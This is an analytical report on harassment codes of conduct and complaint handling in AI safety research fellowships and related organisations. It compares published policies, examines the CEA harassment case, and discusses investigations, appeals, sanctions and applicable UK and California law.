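No public code turned up for MATS, SPAR, LASR Labs, Astra, ERA or Pivotal, for the research organisation FAR.AI, or for LISA, a shared office in London. (The "MATS Mentoring Standards" at the University of California, San Diego, belong to a materials science programme.) Any of these organisations may give fellows and mentors a code privately, but applicants can't read it before choosing a programme, and former fellows may have lost access to it by the time they decide to complain.

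A public code for a shared office would be especially useful. According to LISA's *Strategy Overview*, its centre houses programmes including MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal, along with small organisations and independent researchers. Pivotal fellows spend nine weeks there with an external mentor and a Pivotal research manager, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open*. If an independent researcher at the next desk harasses a fellow, Pivotal may have no authority over that person, but LISA could ask the researcher to leave.

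Four organisations publish codes that are complete enough to compare:

- AI Safety South Africa's *Code of Conduct*, last updated in March 2026, covers a national network and its events.
- BlueDot Impact's *Policies* covers people taking its courses.
- AI Security Forum's *Code of Conduct* covers an event in 2024.
- PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* covers a campaign group. PauseAI's *Sexual Harassment Policy* and PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* add detail.

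None of these organisations wrote its code specifically for research mentoring, so the table shows what is normal in related organisations, not what a MATS or LASR fellow would find in their own programme's code.

| Code | Are mentors covered? | Romantic advances | Independent contact | Retaliation | Sanctions | Appeal | Sharing findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety South Africa | Only as community members | Not through its channels; consider power first | Yes | No rule | Private conversation up to a permanent ban | By the sanctioned person, to the director | May report to other organisations |
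| BlueDot Impact | Only if they count as course participants | No unwelcome romantic attention | No | No rule | Warnings or bans for rudeness; none listed for harassment | No rule | No rule |
| AI Security Forum | Only as event participants | No unwelcome sexual attention | No | No rule | Removal from the event | No rule | Tells the person who complained before or when it involves others |
| PauseAI | Only as organisers, volunteers or participants | No unwelcome sexual attention or repeated unwanted invitations | Promised, but "to be confirmed" in mid-2026 | Banned | Reminder up to a permanent ban | By the person who complained, to the external contact | Police and other authorities; no rule on other AI safety groups |

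A conference's rules apply to mentors who attend, like any other participant. But most mentoring happens in one-to-one calls and messages, and it is unclear whether those count as an "event" or a "community space". Many mentors also work for a university or company with its own rules. SPAR's *For Mentors*, for example, invites graduate students, faculty and professionals to run projects. A mentee shouldn't have to work out which institution's rules apply before asking for help.

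Oddly, BlueDot Impact lists penalties for skipping discussions and for rudeness but none for harassment, although it would presumably remove a serious harasser. Someone who skips discussions may get a formal written warning or, in very rare cases, lose their place on the course. Rudeness can lead to a warning or a ban. BlueDot's process for sharing information with employers is only for recruitment. With a participant's permission, it shares parts of their application, which employers may use only in the participant's favour.

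The AI Security Forum asked people to "give each other the benefit of explaining behaviour" they found unwelcome. This advice is sensible between equals, who may have misunderstood each other, but a junior researcher will find it much harder to tell someone who might hire them that a hand on the shoulder was unwelcome. The forum also invited people to contact its on-site organiser immediately with any concern, so nobody had to confront the other person first.

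PauseAI's rules are the most complete of the four. They forbid retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, seeks support or takes part in an investigation. A report made in good faith does not count as false just because it is unsubstantiated, which matters to a mentee who truthfully reports a private conversation but can't prove what was said.

PauseAI wrote that an independent route for complaints "must always be available", but by mid-2026 it had not named the external adviser who was to provide one. People were supposed to go to this adviser if their complaint was about a senior leader or the person who normally receives complaints, or if they were unhappy with the outcome of their own complaint. Until PauseAI names the adviser, they have nobody independent to contact.

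### The South African code

AI Safety South Africa offers four ways to report a problem: a form, a contact on its own team, an external contact and the executive director. The external contact is most useful to someone whose complaint is about the core team. People can submit the form anonymously. The organisation promises to read and act on anonymous reports, but it can't reply to them directly. If someone gives their name, whoever handles the report discusses next steps with them before acting.

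The appeal process is the weakest part of the code. A sanctioned person can appeal by emailing the director, at the same address the code gives for complaints to leadership. Suppose a fellow tells the director that a mentor keeps asking her out, and the director suspends the mentor. The mentor's appeal then goes to the director, who has to judge their own decision. The code also does not say that the external contact can overrule the director, and it offers no appeal to a fellow whose complaint results in no action.

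Even a small organisation can fix this with few resources. ForHumanity, a charity that develops audits of AI systems, allows either its executive director or its board to exclude someone under its *Code of Conduct*, and the excluded person can appeal to whichever of the two did not make the decision. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, has a subcommittee review complaints under its *Code of Conduct for Conferences and Events* (2019). A programme without an active board could ask the director of another programme to hear its appeals.

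AI Safety South Africa warns that romantic advances can make people uncomfortable, especially when they come from someone with influence or authority. It asks members to think about power before approaching anyone, and forbids them from using its WhatsApp or Slack channels to start a romance. A member who is interested in another should approach them outside official programming and accept a refusal. This keeps flirting out of project channels, but a mentor could still ask a mentee out in a bar that evening, when she has just as much to lose by saying no. A ban on advances by mentors to their current mentees would protect her both during and outside the programme's activities.

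Two other rules could make a nervous fellow hesitate to ask for help. Members may repeat what someone said in the network's spaces but not who said it, and they should avoid activities that could compromise the organisation's reputation. A fellow might reasonably wonder whether she can tell a friend, or another programme, what her mentor said to her. AI Safety South Africa almost certainly doesn't mean to discourage complaints, since it asks people who are unsure whether to report something to "err on the side of disclosure". A sentence exempting complaints and requests for support would make clear that she can.

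The March text may no longer be the main set of rules. The Cape Institute for Safe AI's *Code of Conduct*, dated 5 September 2026, makes the institute responsible for community health in both its own spaces and AI Safety South Africa's. The institute runs fellowships, courses and hackathons, so a fellow who has trouble with the same person at a course and at a network event now has one organisation to go to.

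### Rules that name the mentor's power

The Math Alliance, a US network that matches students with mentors to help them earn doctorates in the mathematical sciences, is much more direct. Its *Procedures for Incident Reporting and Response* asks members to be conscious of "stark power differentials between mentors and scholars". It adds that fear of retaliation can make it hard for a scholar to express discomfort, turn down an advance or report a violation.

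Wise makes a similar argument, but here it is part of the rules. Once a mentor has read in the rules that a mentee may be too afraid to object, he can't easily defend himself by saying that his mentee never objected.

The Math Alliance sends complaints to Purdue University's Title IX office, which deals with sex discrimination under US federal law. People can report anonymously or ask to meet an ombuds, a neutral adviser who explains the options but does not investigate. The Alliance refers reports of harassment to the accused person's home institution and reports of crimes to the police.

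An independent alignment fellowship can copy the warning about power more easily than the offices that support it. All 20 North American universities in *Evaluating sexual violence prevention and response strategies in higher education* had an ombuds office. A fellowship with a dozen staff would have to hire an ombuds or share one with other programmes. Referring a complaint to a mentor's home institution may also achieve less in alignment, because the mentor's employer may be an AI company with no formal connection to the fellowship.

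The Math Alliance's list of unacceptable behaviour does not include retaliation, even though its rules explain how fear of retaliation silences people. PauseAI forbids retaliation but doesn't discuss mentors. An alignment programme should forbid retaliation, discuss mentors, and give an example of retaliation that isn't obvious, such as leaving a complainant off a list of people to introduce to an employer.

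Apart Research, an AI safety organisation that runs research sprints and fellowships, has a *Sexual Misconduct Policy and Complaints Procedure* that covers contractors, volunteers and affiliates as well as employees. The organisation also requires board members to disclose a romantic or sexual relationship with any employee, contractor, fellow or regular volunteer within 48 hours. A programme could easily apply the same deadline to its mentors, even if it doesn't employ them.

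CEEALAR, a residential centre, applies its code to guests, grantees, staff and trustees throughout their stay and at related social events. UKAIRS's *Code of Conduct* also covers unofficial social gatherings, and singles out unwelcome advances by someone with authority over the other person. Rules this broad suit fellowships, where much of the contact happens after work. At ERA, for instance, fellows often have dinner together and then go to a programme social activity.

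People who attend events at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk commit to reporting any violation of its code of conduct. This could spread the burden of complaining, because a fellow who sees a mentor humiliate someone has already agreed to report it. But if the duty also applies to the person who was humiliated, she breaks the code by keeping quiet. A better rule would require staff and mentors to report violations they see, and let the target decide whether to report.

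### What funders require

Funders can use conflict-of-interest policies, which keep personal ties out of grant decisions, and conduct conditions, which require funded organisations to prevent and deal with mistreatment. The funder in Wise's example had a conflict-of-interest policy that required staff to withdraw from decisions about a partner.

A policy that covers only partners and relatives would miss several ties that matter in mentoring. Some Astra mentors work for Coefficient Giving, so a grantmaker there could one day assess a former mentee. He may overrate her application if they worked well together, or, if she once complained about him, he could retaliate with a lukewarm comment that nobody would recognise as retaliation. A good policy would require him to withdraw in both situations. It would also cover outside advisers, such as the panel that the Survival and Flourishing Fund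 consults. However, a grantmaker can withdraw discreetly only if he doesn't have to tell colleagues about a confidential complaint.

Funders in other sciences commonly attach conduct conditions to grants, as Wellcome and the US government do. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a smaller funder that also runs fellowships and conferences, applies its code of conduct to the projects it sponsors as well as its own events. The code forbids retaliation, and the corporation can permanently bar offenders from future programmes. It may also exclude people whom a current or former employer, a school or a court has found responsible for harassment or other serious misconduct.

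Like the reference checks at some universities, that last rule misses anyone who left before an investigation reached a finding.

We found no public conduct condition of this kind for Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though their private grant agreements may contain one. The closest public example in the communities around AI safety is the veto the Effective Ventures boards reserved over grants to Cotton-Barratt, but it applied to one person after an investigation.

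### The October 2026 call for minimum standards

On 25 October 2026, Frances Lorenz, Sarah Gokhale and a colleague who signs as Geetha asked people in AI safety to tell them about sexual harassment, workplace harassment and discrimination. They wrote that they had heard many firsthand accounts of missing or ineffective reporting systems and of organisations mishandling complaints. They plan to use the incidents people report to persuade Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FLF to require minimum standards from the organisations they fund, and to publish an open letter that people in the field can sign.

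Someone reporting an incident fills in a form and then has a 30-minute call with one of the three. They have to identify themselves to that person but can stay anonymous to the other two. They decide what the organisers may share and with whom, and can change their mind later. The organisers will break confidence only to warn someone about an imminent threat to their safety. Secondhand accounts are accepted if the person reporting witnessed the incident or has evidence of it.

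The three know the problem from experience, but they are not neutral. Lorenz has written about being sexually harassed at CEA, which she says mishandled her case before it ended in a settlement. Gokhale says she left CEA because of how it treated Lorenz, and Geetha supported Lorenz through the process. Gokhale now works at Coefficient Giving, one of the funders they hope to persuade. They say the project is unfunded and independent of their employers.

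A collection of volunteered incidents can't show how common misconduct is. Gokhale writes that she witnesses sexual harassment and discrimination in AI safety every week, which is a serious claim but still one person's impression. The organisers' published method doesn't include hearing from the people accused, so it isn't suited to deciding who did what, but it is better suited to finding gaps in procedures. If five fellows say their programme gave them nobody to complain to, the programme can easily show whether that is true.

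The organisers admit they don't have full details of each funder's existing standards, but what they know has disappointed them. A funder that already has good rules could answer this criticism by publishing them. No public response from any of the four had been found by early December, but six weeks is a short time for a funder to change its grant conditions.

Minimum standards could fail in two ways. Small organisations may be unable to meet them, since a group with three staff can't run an independent investigation of one of its own. Others may copy a code from the internet to satisfy the funder and never use it. A funder could address the first problem by paying for an outside contact that many grantees share. For the second, it could ask each grantee to name the person who would receive a complaint and the person who would hear an appeal. In early 2026, AI Safety South Africa and PauseAI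 would both have had trouble naming someone to hear an appeal.

### Do rules and training change behaviour?

US companies had a legal reason to adopt harassment rules whether or not the rules worked. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled that companies could use training and grievance procedures to protect themselves in some harassment lawsuits (Kalev, 2020). A grievance procedure is a formal way to report harassment and request a hearing.

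It is hard to test such programmes by counting complaints, because a good procedure may encourage more people to complain. Dobbin and Kalev looked at women's share of management jobs instead. They reasoned that women often quit after being harassed, so this share should rise if a programme reduces harassment and fall if it makes matters worse.

Dobbin and Kalev studied 805 companies from 1971 to 2002. According to the Harvard Gazette (2019), they combined a survey about the companies' harassment programmes with annual federal figures on the sex, race and ethnicity of private-sector workers. They then examined how the share of women in management changed after a company adopted each programme. Their slides on related research, *Anti-Harassment Programs* (2017), describe surveying 829 workplaces about their past employment practices and adjusting for labour-market conditions.

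| Programme | Women in management afterwards | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance procedure | Fell | People who complain face retaliation |
| Training for all employees | Could fall | It treats trainees as suspects |
| Training for managers | Rose | It treats managers as victims' allies and teaches them how to step in |

The programmes worked better at companies that already had more women managers. Dobbin and Kalev attribute this to women being less likely than men to react badly to complaints and training.

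These results don't show that grievance procedures cause more harassment. Suppose a company has 100 women managers, of whom ten are harassed each year and two of those ten leave. A new procedure deters some harassers, so the number of women harassed falls to eight. But four of the eight complain, colleagues retaliate, and three of those four leave, along with one woman who stayed silent. Harassment has fallen by a fifth, but the procedure has failed by the study's measure because twice as many women have left.

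The companies also chose when to introduce these programmes. A company that set up a grievance procedure after a scandal might have lost women because of the scandal. Following the same companies for 32 years helps to separate a programme's effect from lasting differences between companies, but not from the effects of other events at the same time. The data also end 15 years before #MeToo and cover company managers, not trainees in short fellowships.

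The finding on grievance procedures is still a useful warning because it agrees with survey findings on retaliation. A fellowship that invites complaints without protecting the people who make them may lose the fellows it meant to help.

Evidence from universities is thinner. *Integration of gender-transformative interventions into health professional education reform*, a 2016 expert review, found that most of the institutions' policies banned retaliation, but that flawed procedures or a climate of intimidation could make such bans useless. The policy at Stellenbosch University in South Africa required an advisory and disciplinary committee, but an assessment found that many managers didn't know about the policy, and that the committee's members were so busy that their training was hard to schedule. A fellowship that relies on one volunteer to handle complaints could easily have the same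 problem.

Training is common, but its record is poor. *Evaluating sexual violence prevention and response strategies in higher education* found compulsory courses at 14 of the 20 universities it studied. *Can Brief Empathy Training Increase Sexual Harassment Bystander Intervention Intentions?* notes that harassment has not significantly declined despite organisations' heavy reliance on training. Training may still have helped, since harassment might have increased without it.

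The same caution applies to *Sexual Harassment of Cisgender Women University Students*, which concludes that training only at the start of a job or degree is unlikely to work because harassment remains common. It argues more convincingly that short courses usually focus on sexual advances and coercion, even though sexist put-downs are much more common. A mentor could finish such a course without learning that his jokes about women in mathematics were a problem.

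The result on managers is the most promising for an alignment programme. Research managers could practise what to say when a mentor belittles someone, and so could other mentors, who might need to step in. No study has tested this in a fellowship, but it takes only an afternoon and doesn't require a fellow to make a complaint.

### How a code can help without deterring anyone

A code is unlikely to deter a determined harasser. Rosenthal and colleagues found a reporting rate of 6.4%. At that rate, if a programme upheld half of all reports, a mentor who harassed one fellow would have about a 3% chance of being sanctioned (0.064 × 0.5). Replacing a warning with a permanent ban would not change that chance. A mentor who sees nothing wrong with his behaviour may not think about sanctions at all.

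A code can still help a mentee recognise misconduct. Someone in their first research job may not know whether a mentor is allowed to demand weekend work or ask them on a date. If the code covers such cases with examples, the mentee doesn't have to ask a stranger whether what happened to them was misconduct. The examples also show well-meaning mentors what is still allowed, which gives them less reason to avoid junior women.

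Clear rules also make it easier for other people to step in. In Emerson's theory, a group can limit a senior person's authority, but only if its members agree on the limits. If a rule forbids mocking a mentee's work, a research manager can cite it after the first incident. Without the rule, the manager would have to argue that the mentor had been unkind, and the mentor could reply that he was only being honest.

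The accused benefit from written rules too. When mentors know the rules and possible penalties in advance, the programme is less likely to make up a punishment in anger. It will also find it harder to ban an unpopular mentor for something it forgave in a famous one.

What leaders say about a code of conduct probably matters more than its text. Corbett and colleagues interviewed 30 US workers who had experienced sexual harassment, most of them from service jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area. Most had worked for several organisations, and few had been harassed in all of them, so they could compare workplaces. They thought it helped when leaders raised the subject before anything had happened, because this showed that the leaders knew harassment was possible and would punish it. The study recorded these perceptions and did not measure harassment rates, but they fit the finding by Willness and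 colleagues that harassment is more common where people think their organisation tolerates it. A programme director may therefore achieve more by spending five minutes on the code on the first day than by putting a link to it in the welcome email.

A mentee can also check whether a specific promise has been kept. PauseAI promises to acknowledge a complaint within three working days. If three weeks pass without a reply, the person who complained can show that PauseAI broke its promise, even if they can't yet prove anything about the person they accused.

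But a promise a programme can't keep is dangerous. In the earlier example, Ines stayed silent because she understood the risk of reporting her mentor on her own. If her programme had promised her protection from retaliation in its code, she might have reported him and suffered for it anyway. A programme that can't investigate a mentor or protect a fellow after she leaves should say so in its code, and name someone outside the programme who can help.

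## How should a complaint be handled when everyone knows everyone?

Someone with no stake in the outcome should investigate, and the complainant and the mentor should each get to answer what the other says. Anyone who later makes a decision about the mentor should know what the investigation found. These ordinary rules are hard to follow in a field as small as alignment research. The investigator may be a friend of the mentor, and a private warning to a few programmes may be enough to end his mentoring.

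### The harassment case at CEA

The best-documented recent complaint in these communities arose at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). It concerned two colleagues rather than a mentor and mentee, but a fellowship handling a complaint would have to go through the same stages. Frances Lorenz, who worked on CEA's conferences, published her account in February 2026, and Zach Robinson, the chief executive, replied publicly.

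| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | A colleague sent HR, the chief executive and three other people a document containing private and sexual information about Lorenz |
| The next nine months | CEA did not investigate, and more staff received the document |
| August 2025 | Lorenz complained to CEA's legal team, which opened an investigation |
| October 2025 | The legal team told her that outside lawyers had found harassment. She later resigned and appealed to the board |
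| By February 2026 | A second outside investigator found sexual harassment, and found that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The colleague left, and CEA and Lorenz reached a settlement with no confidentiality clause |

Robinson apologised, called CEA's mistakes serious and did not dispute either finding. The two accounts differ mainly over why nobody acted for nine months. Robinson said that the colleague had complained to HR about someone's behaviour, and that staff focused on evaluating those complaints and on their duties to the colleague, and so failed to investigate what he had written about Lorenz. Lorenz replied that this made no sense to her, because he had sent the document to five people at the start, and at least 11 of about 50 staff eventually received it.

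It is also unclear why the outcome changed. After the first finding, the colleague kept his job and could attend the same events as Lorenz. After the appeal, CEA began a process that ended in his resignation. Lorenz knows of two things that had changed by then. She had told the board she would write publicly, and a senior man in the community had raised the case with Robinson. Robinson gave no reason for the different outcome and said the law limited what he could disclose. The second report went further than the first, which might explain the change by itself.

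Neither investigator's report is public, so outsiders have to rely on what Lorenz quotes. She writes that the second investigator found no evidence that managers had recognised the harassment and ignored it. Neither account gives the colleague's full version. An investigator's opinion that CEA failed in a legal duty is not a court ruling, and Lorenz agreed in the settlement not to bring legal claims.

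### First contact

A fellow will probably take a complaint first to someone she trusts, such as her research manager or a housemate. In a small field, that person may know her mentor well. They may play the complaint down because the behaviour doesn't sound like him, or ask him about it privately before she has agreed. A programme can reduce this risk by naming two contacts who work for different organisations. Whoever hears the complaint should write down what she said, in her words, along with the date and what she wants to happen. They should leave detailed questions to an investigator.

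HR also made a mistake in the CEA case. It received a complaint that was itself harassment of a third person, and addressed the colleague's grievance but not the harassment. Lorenz has said that when the document arrived, HR could have told the colleague to stop sharing it, restricted access to it, and asked him to rewrite his complaint without personal information about others. HR could then have treated his conduct towards the third person as a separate matter. He would have kept his right to complain, but complaining would not have protected him from the consequences of what he wrote.

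The same thing could happen in a fellowship. A mentor may have a fair complaint about a fellow's missed deadlines and add three paragraphs about her mental health. The programme should look into the deadlines, remove the paragraphs before anyone else reads them, and ask the mentor why he wrote them.

### What CEA's community health team can do

A fellow with ties to effective altruism might instead contact the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). According to CEA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the team listens to people who have experienced harm, talks to people who have caused it and advises organisations. It also restricts people from attending CEA's events, although other staff run admissions. It doesn't provide therapy or restorative justice, in which the person who caused harm tries to repair it with the person they hurt.

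The team has no authority over an independent fellowship, a company or a shared house. If a MATS mentor harassed a fellow, the team could talk to him, keep him out of a CEA conference and offer MATS advice, but only MATS could remove him as a mentor.

Most of its work is therefore persuasion. *The community health team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022) summarises the cases of this kind that the team handled in about a year, 19 by Wise's count. In two of them she told someone to stay away from at least one CEA conference. In many others she advised a local group or a funder, or spoke to the people involved. In one case a group organiser asked for help after a member reported unwanted touching, but the member didn't want the other person to know about the report, so there was little Wise could suggest.

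The team is also only partly independent because it belongs to CEA. Complaints about its manager go to her own manager or to the head of CEA. If someone complains about a person who ranks above the team or controls its funding, the team consults CEA's leaders or lawyers about alternatives, such as an outside opinion. That works badly when the complaint is about those leaders. According to *Community Health & Special Projects*, the team considered separating from CEA while a law firm was investigating its handling of the Cotton-Barratt case, but it is still part of CEA.

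The team is not CEA's HR department either. Lorenz went to the team after a recipient of the document told her about it. As she understands it, the team tried to step in, but CEA replied that the team should not get involved in an HR issue. Separating the two roles can be sensible, but here it left her dependent on an HR department that had already read the document and done nothing.

Another difficulty is that funders have asked Wise what she thinks of people they might support. In 2021 she told someone by email that it was hard to keep complaints made to CEA separate from what funders hear. When someone later quoted the email in public, Wise said that she would keep specific confidences but might give a funder a general impression, and that she should develop a clearer policy. One effective altruist then objected that they did not feel safe talking to someone who was also an evaluator.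 The team now promises that if someone privately volunteers unflattering information about themselves, and the team has no other source for it, it won't by default use that information against them. A fellowship can avoid the problem by choosing a contact who never advises funders or employers.

The team can be useful despite these limits. *my experience with the community health team* is a favourable account of how it handled inappropriate touching at a conference in 2021. The team is probably most useful for advice and for problems at events that CEA controls.

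### Confidentiality and its limits

Whoever receives a complaint should explain what they can't keep secret before they hear the details. Under the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024), people can keep their identity from the rest of the team, let the accused person know only the general type of concern, or ask the team to wait until someone else complains, a form of information escrow.

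The policy also lets the team break confidence if someone is in serious danger or if the law requires it. The team may also have to tell lawyers or managers if the accused person worked for Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA when the policy took effect. To find out whether that applies, someone could email an assistant a list of names, including a few irrelevant ones to hide which person they mean, and ask which of them worked there. They could also describe a situation to a caseworker without naming anyone and ask whether the team would have to report it. A fellowship could easily copy both ideas.

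A mentor with only one or two fellows can often guess who complained, so the programme should warn the fellow of this and let her see the exact wording of the complaint before it goes to him.

Unlike some universities, Wise won't break a confidence for the good of the community, because she expects that people would then stop confiding in her. As a result, the team sometimes learns of alarming behaviour and can do very little about it. Her policy makes sense for an adviser without much authority, but a fellowship director has a stronger duty to act, since the director chose the mentor and keeps sending fellows to him. One solution is for a programme to have both an outside adviser who can promise near-complete secrecy and staff who say openly that they will have to act on some kinds of report.

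### Interim measures

Interim measures are temporary steps that a programme takes before it knows who is right. They are meant to stop further harm and protect the investigation, so they should disrupt both people's work as little as possible. A fellow who has complained about her mentor usually needs another supervisor within days. The mentor should also stop assessing her extension or writing her references, and she may need a reference from someone else who knows her work.

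Separating two people is difficult when the whole field uses the same few offices and conferences, and the easiest solution is often to move the person who complained. Lorenz asked CEA to bar the colleague temporarily from staff retreats and from EA Global, the conference she helped organise. Attending was optional for him but central to her job. Even after the first finding of harassment, CEA invited them both and issued a no-contact order instead. She says staff suggested separate walking routes and meal times in the office. She found the arrangement intolerable and resigned.

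A better rule is that whoever would lose less by staying away should do so. If a mentor can take part in a workshop by video and the fellow is presenting her only paper there, he should join by video. Because he may be innocent, the programme should set an end date for the restriction, keep paying him if it already does, and tell other people only that supervision has changed for now.

### Who investigates

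In the Cotton-Barratt case, Wise had no formal way to hand over a complaint about a friend. The boards of Effective Ventures concluded that this damaged the investigation's credibility. Few people could check her decisions, partly because her manager knew only some of the accusations. Wise later wrote that she wished she had asked the women for permission to consult a colleague or give them the case.

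The team has since changed how it works. In one difficult case, two staff members each wrote down their questions and proposals before comparing them, so that neither could just defer to the other. The team also has a list of people whose cases a caseworker should hand over where possible, including close friends, housemates, current and former partners, and anyone who has personally funded the caseworker. A fellowship should add co-authors and likely future employers.

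Hiring an outside lawyer is not enough if insiders collect the evidence. In the first CEA investigation, outside counsel decided whether the conduct was harassment, but CEA's own legal team conducted the interviews. Lorenz also says that CEA did not investigate the managers who had received the document and done nothing. CEA told her that investigating them would have caused delay, and that it had wanted to finish quickly for her sake. That may be true, but the decision also suited the managers, and nobody had asked her whether she would prefer to wait.

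An investigator should interview people personally, declare any ties in writing, and have permission to examine how the programme itself behaved. Both the fellow and the mentor should be able to object to the choice of investigator. A law firm may cost more than a small programme can afford, so several programmes could share one investigator, or ask for help from a fellowship in an unrelated field such as ecology. Even an outsider isn't perfectly neutral if the programme pays them and might hire them again. Lorenz and her two colleagues plan to include guidance on conflicts of interest in complaints among their recommendations to the field.

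### Hearing both sides

The mentor should receive written notice of what he is accused of doing, with enough detail about dates and places to answer it. He needs time to reply, a chance to suggest witnesses and documents, and permission to bring someone to the interview. The notice should forbid him to retaliate or to contact the fellow about the complaint.

Hearing from the accused matters because people can be wrong about what happened or leave out something important. Wise reports that her view sometimes changed a lot after she heard from them. In one case, someone had publicly called a community member abusive, and after speaking to both, she thought the accuser was, if anything, more in the wrong.

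The person who complained needs the same chance. CEA did not let Lorenz see the document before the first decision, although the investigation was about its contents. The second investigator criticised this. A fellow should see the mentor's reply, apart from private information about other people, because she may have messages that contradict it.

Some people will complain only if the accused never finds out they did. Wise describes a composite example, "Steve", whose former partner found him intimidating and whom others called pushy. None of them wanted him to know they had spoken to her. She barred him from CEA events and told him she couldn't explain why. Wise accepts that this would be unfair if the concerns were false, and says that in such cases she tries to weigh the possible harm to the accused against the possible harm to others.

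One critic replied that courts developed due process for good reasons, and that a community that acts on secret allegations will eventually repeat the injustices that made due process necessary. This objection is strong when the penalty is heavy or lasting. Being excluded from one conference is much less harmful than losing every mentoring role without learning why.

Until the mentor has had a chance to answer, a programme can limit itself to steps that accuse nobody. For example, it could give every fellow a second supervisor, have research managers join project meetings for a month, or survey the whole cohort. If this produces evidence independent of the original complaint, the programme can put it to the mentor without breaking any promise it made to the complainant.

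### How sure the programme has to be

Civil courts in Britain and the United States usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. British lawyers call this the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it a preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require far greater certainty because they can send people to prison. A fellowship can't, so the civil standard is a sensible basis for its findings.

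A simple calculation shows why the same evidence may justify one response but not another. Let W be the harm of sanctioning an innocent mentor, M the harm of failing to sanction a guilty one, and p the probability that the complaint is true. A sanction does more good than harm on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + M)

Suppose that moving a fellow to another supervisor would do 1 point of harm to an innocent mentor, while leaving her with a guilty one would do 9 points of harm. The programme should then move her if the complaint is at least 10% likely to be true. If excluding an innocent mentor for a year and keeping a guilty one would each do 5 points of harm, the threshold for exclusion is 50%. If other programmes copy the exclusion and the harm to an innocent mentor triples to 15 points, the threshold rises to 75%.

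These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the harms precisely. A director who chose a new threshold for each case could also raise it for a famous mentor. The programme should therefore set two standards in advance. Temporary steps should require a reasonable concern, and findings should require that the allegation is more likely than not to be true. The programme can then reserve the heaviest sanctions for cases where the evidence is well above the minimum.

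A small field also makes evidence look stronger than it is, because witnesses talk to each other before anyone interviews them. The investigator should ask each witness what they saw, what they heard from others, and when. A message that a fellow sent to a friend on the night of the incident is usually better evidence than several people's opinions of the mentor's character.

### The decision and the sanction

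At least two people should make the decision, and one of them should come from outside the programme. They should settle what happened before anyone mentions how good the mentor's research is. Otherwise, someone who believes the mentor's work may prevent a catastrophe could doubt evidence they would accept about a stranger. Bias can also work against the mentor. After public criticism, a director may want to look tough, and an unpopular mentor is easier to punish.

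The sanction should depend on the conduct, the harm it caused, any earlier warnings, and whether the mentor is likely to do it again. A mentor who made one crude joke and apologised may need only a warning. The programme should not reuse a mentor who offered a reference in exchange for sex.

EV's two-year ban on Cotton-Barratt had precise terms. He could still enter a shared office for a specific meeting if a member invited him, and he could still post on the movement's online forum. After the two years ended, he would have to ask the boards' permission to join overnight events. That condition fits the case, since one woman had been a guest in his house.

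Even after a sanction, the fellow may need help to make up for what she has lost, such as more weeks of funding, another supervisor who can judge her work, or a written statement that she left the project through no fault of her own. Lorenz writes that when she asked for help with a job she felt unable to continue, the conversation kept turning to new policies that might protect other people later.

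### Appeals

Both parties should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision. Good grounds for an appeal include new evidence, an unfair procedure, and a sanction that is far too heavy or too light. A short deadline, such as three weeks, spares them months of uncertainty.

In the CEA case, the complainant needed an appeal, though organisations often think of appeals as a protection for the accused. The first investigation had applied the legal test for harassment but not the one for sexual harassment. CEA's lawyers said this was because she had never specifically asked for it. A complainant can't be expected to know which tests exist, so an investigator should apply every test that fits the facts.

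The person hearing an appeal in a small field may know everyone involved, and may also have to protect the organisation. During Lorenz's appeal, a board member asked for an informal call, separate from the investigation, and raised a possible settlement. She does not say that he tried to silence her, and CEA later agreed to leave out a confidentiality clause. But someone with less support could easily take such a call as a hint to drop the appeal. A lawyer not involved in deciding the appeal should handle any settlement.

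### Which law protects a fellow?

A fellow with a stipend may be neither an employee nor a student, so the best-known harassment laws may not clearly apply to her. How the programme works in practice matters as well as what she signed, because a court can decide that she is an employee even if her contract calls her a grantee.

In California, the Fair Employment and Housing Act protects employees, job applicants, unpaid interns, volunteers and some contractors from harassment. An employer can also be responsible for harassment by an outsider if it knew or should have known about it and did not act promptly. This could matter when the mentor works elsewhere. The act may still not protect a paid fellow, because she isn't an unpaid intern and its definition of a contractor is aimed at people who run their own business.

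Section 51.9 of California's Civil Code may fit better. It lets people sue over sexual harassment in a professional relationship even if neither person employs the other. Its examples include teachers and investors, and it extends to similar relationships. Since 2019 it has also covered people who present themselves as able to help someone form a professional relationship with them or with a third party. A mentor who promises introductions to employers does something very close to that. The harassment must be severe or pervasive and have caused loss or injury, which can include emotional distress.

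In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 defines employment broadly enough to include anyone with a contract to do work personally. A fellow who must do research in return for her stipend may qualify, but someone who receives a grant with no duties probably won't. The act also forbids harassment by providers of vocational training, which includes work experience and training for employment. A fellowship that advertises how many of its alumni find jobs in the field looks much like vocational training, though a tribunal would have to decide. Northern Ireland has separate laws.

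Since October 2024, British employers have also had a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment of their employees, which is the duty the second CEA investigator was referring to. The Employment Rights Act 2025 strengthens it to "all reasonable steps" and makes employers liable for harassment by third parties. The government scheduled both changes for October 2026. The duty would help a fellow only if she counts as an employee under the Equality Act.

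These laws leave out much misconduct. A mentor who humiliates all his fellows equally may break no equality law in either place. It may also be unclear whom a British fellow can sue if her mentor is a volunteer whose employer has no link to the programme. Deadlines for claims can be as short as a few months, so she should get advice before an internal investigation ends. Whatever her status, British data protection law lets her ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about her, as Lorenz did with CEA. This right doesn't cover confidential references.

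### Who should hear the result

The fellow and the mentor should both receive the findings and the main reasons for them in writing. After the first investigation, CEA told Lorenz that it was taking some actions it couldn't disclose, so she couldn't judge whether she would be safe at work. A programme may have to keep some details confidential, but a fellow needs to know whether she will meet the mentor again and whether he can still influence decisions about her.

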